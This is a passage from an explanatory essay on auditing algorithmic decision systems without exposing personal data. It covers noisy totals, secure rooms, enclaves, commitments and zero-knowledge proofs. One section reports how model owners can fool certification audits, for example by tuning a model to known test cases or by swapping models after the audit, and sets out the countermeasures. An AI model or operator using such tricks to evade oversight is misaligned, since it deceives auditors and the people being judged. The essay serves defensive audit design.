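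Small samples of real records did worse than noisy totals. When the parole model labelled Black people as likely to reoffend seven percentage points more often than white people, over 10% of samples of 1,000 records showed bias against white people instead, as did a quarter of samples of 500. An office that hands over a few hundred real files may therefore expose more about individuals than one that publishes noisy totals, while giving the auditor a less accurate answer. But Zaccour and colleagues compared only two large racial groups on simple measures, so their results are weak evidence about small minorities or problems nobody thought to measure.

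A company can also give the auditor an artificial dataset instead of totals. In *P2NIA* (2025), the company creates this dataset from its records, using differential privacy, and hands it over once. The auditor can then run many calculations on it without further requests or further loss of privacy. But because the company makes the dataset, a dishonest company could supply data that makes it look fair.

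### Secure rooms and enclaves

Auditors sometimes need to read individual files, for example to find out whether investigators wrote "fraud" on a form that a claimant had misunderstood. In a secure research room, they can do this on computers that don't let them copy anything out, and staff check their results before anything leaves the room. The American research data centres that Talbert recommends in The Regulatory Review work this way. He adds that researchers have no reason to game the system and can be shielded from the political pressures on regulators.

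A room lets an auditor follow up on surprising results and combine traits freely, both of which were slow under Amsterdam's arrangement. But it also lets a stranger read Anna's file. She has to rely on the auditor's discretion and on staff noticing when the difference between two harmless-looking tables could reveal information about her.

A secure enclave can run an auditor's tests without a person reading the files. It is a part of a computer chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't look inside. The office loads its model and files, the auditor loads the tests, and only the agreed totals come out. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so the auditor can check that the office did not replace the tests. In Amsterdam, this could have shown that the city ran the journalists' tests as written.

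An enclave could not have shown that the city loaded the right files, since the chip processes invented applicants the same way as real ones. Totals from an enclave can also reveal individuals' data through differencing (subtracting one total from another) unless the program adds noise. Users also have to trust the chip's maker and design, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing, power use and similar signals.

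### Proving facts about a hidden rule

Cryptography can replace some of this trust with mathematical proof. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that technical tools could do more for fairness than demands for transparency. A Microsoft summary of a talk on the same idea, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, describes how an organisation could prove that it had applied its policy correctly while keeping all or part of the policy secret.

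The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The office publishes a string of characters calculated from its points table and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the table from the string, and the office can't later pass off a different table as the original. Without the random number, anyone could calculate the string for every plausible table and see which one matched.

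The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The benefits office's table is simple enough to show how this can work. One standard kind of commitment to a number w is

C(w, r) = g^w × h^r

where r is the random number, and g and h are public values in a number system that makes it impractical to work backwards to w. Multiplying such commitments adds up the hidden numbers. The office commits separately to the weights for a missed appointment, a recent move and addiction treatment. Anna has one of each, so anyone who knows her facts can multiply the three:

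C(2, r₁) × C(5, r₂) × C(8, r₃) = C(15, r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

The result is a commitment to her score, which nobody outside the office can read. The office then adds a proof that the score is at least 10. Anna now knows that the office flagged her under the rule it had committed to, rather than a special rule invented for her. She doesn't know which fact led to the flag, so she would still need an explanation.

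The office could use the same approach for an audit. It would commit to the past cases as well and prove, for example, that its rates of wrongful flags for two groups differ by less than two percentage points. The auditor would see neither the cases nor the table. But the auditor would get only a yes or no answer to a question chosen in advance, whereas the four counts from Amsterdam let the journalists notice things they had not expected.

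### What the proofs cost

Early systems were too slow for anything but tiny models. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that an earlier system, FairProof, took about four minutes to prove that a single decision by a 130-parameter neural network was fair. OATH reduces the work by checking only a sample of past decisions. *FairZK* (2025) derives a measure of fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the people being judged, without examining individual cases.

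*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves that small changes to one person's data would not change the result. A hospital might use it to show that a typing error in a patient's symptoms can't alter a risk rating. The system's owner first uses ordinary methods to calculate limits on how far the output can move, then proves only that those limits are correct, which is much faster than proving every step of the search for them.

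| System | What the owner proves | Largest model reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | similar people get similar treatment in one case | 130 parameters | about 4 minutes per decision |
| OATH | groups get similar treatment overall | 42.5 million | 9.7 seconds per decision checked |
| FairZK | a fairness measure for the whole model | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | small changes to one case don't matter | 2.9 million | about 5 minutes per case, and 10 seconds to check |

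At OATH's speed, checking 1,000 decisions would take under three hours. PANDA's proofs for 1,600 applicants would take more than five days on a single processor core, though the owner could divide the work among many cores. PANDA's times come from simpler versions of its proofs that don't yet hide everything, and its makers expect full secrecy to increase the times by a small factor. Such delays are tolerable for a yearly audit of a benefits model, but the models behind leading chatbots are thousands of times larger.

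The proofs also cover different properties. PANDA tests whether a small change to a person's file would change the model's result, so a model that wrongly flags every migrant could pass easily. Zhong and colleagues also note that their method can't confirm every true claim, so a failed proof doesn't show that a model is unstable.

### A valid proof about the wrong thing

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six at least partly vulnerable to cheating. The proofs were mathematically sound, but an owner who knows the test cases beforehand can prepare a model that does well on them and behaves differently on other cases. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit's cases and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. Common statistical checks on the training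 data did not reveal the deception.

The remedy is a matter of order. The owner must commit to the model first, and only then may the auditor draw the test cases, at random and from fresh data. Luck and colleagues calculate how many cases this takes. If the auditor accepts models whose measured error is within a margin δ of the permitted level, the chance of passing a model whose true error is more than 2δ above that level is at most

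2 × e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, this is below one in 1,000. An auditor who permits 5% errors would accept a measured 7% and could be almost certain that the true figure was no higher than 9%. With the 1,600 applications in Amsterdam's pilot, the margin would have to be nearly five points for the same certainty, and separate figures for each group would need wider margins still.

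Each audit exposes new people, because an auditor can't keep reusing the same files once the system's owner has learned what is in them. To test a fraud score, somebody also has to investigate each of those people. Before its pilot, Amsterdam had staff re-examine flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. Auditors could do the same, although someone would still be reading private files.

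An owner can also pass the audit with one model and use another afterwards. A commitment helps only if somebody compares later decisions with it. In OATH, each person who gets a decision gives the auditor a sealed record of their request, so the owner can't alter it. The auditor later picks some requests at random, and the owner must prove that the committed model produced those decisions. The scheme adds about a quarter of a second to each decision. The people judged, or software acting for them, must send in the records, and claimants in difficulty are unlikely to do so unless it happens automatically.

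Proving that a system follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are fair. Pauline Kim, a law professor, replied to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. The benefits office could prove that it gives everyone the same 8 points for addiction treatment, even if those points came from investigators' prejudice.

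### What an auditor misses from outside

Audits also differ in how much of the system the auditor can reach. Zaccour and colleagues describe a classification by Casper and colleagues (2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only enter cases and look at the results. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal numbers and retrain it. Grey-box access falls in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, methods and the organisation's own tests. Casper and colleagues argue that more access makes audits more effective.

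For a three-line points table, black-box access is nearly as good as seeing the rule, because testing a few invented claimants would reveal all the weights. For a neural network, an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible cases and may never find the combination that causes trouble. An auditor with access to the network's internal numbers can search for such combinations directly and read out what a language model has inferred about its user, which the model's answers may not show. Franzese and colleagues add that when an auditor finds bias only through outside testing, the company can dismiss it as an overlooked bug.

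Auditors who can't enter cases into a model sometimes build a copy from what they know about it. In the parole simulation, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data for an audit of the copy to work about as well as an audit of the original with all the data.

Documents can matter more than test cases. Amsterdam's staff had labelled past applications as "investigation worthy" or not, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. No number of test cases would have revealed that. Giving an auditor more access also doesn't always expose the people judged any further, since documents about how a label was chosen don't need to include anything about them.

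### What the audit leaves behind

An audit produces its own records, such as the questions asked, the answers, the cases examined and the auditor's notes, and these can reveal more than the published result. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that when AI systems argue a question before a judge, the record of the argument can reveal information that the verdict doesn't require. Similarly, an auditor can publish "no unfair difference found" without revealing anything about Anna, but the list of tests behind that result might include the two questions about her street.

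Some designs make the records public. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, another talk summary, describes logs of automated decisions that use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs so that anyone can check them for tampering. The entries are sealed, but a public entry for each claimant, with a name and a date, would still show who had applied for benefits. The office could use random codes instead of names and publish the entries in batches.

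It would also have to guard the random numbers that seal the entries. A decision to flag or clear someone has only two possible values, so anyone who stole the random numbers could test both values against each entry and learn every decision in the log.
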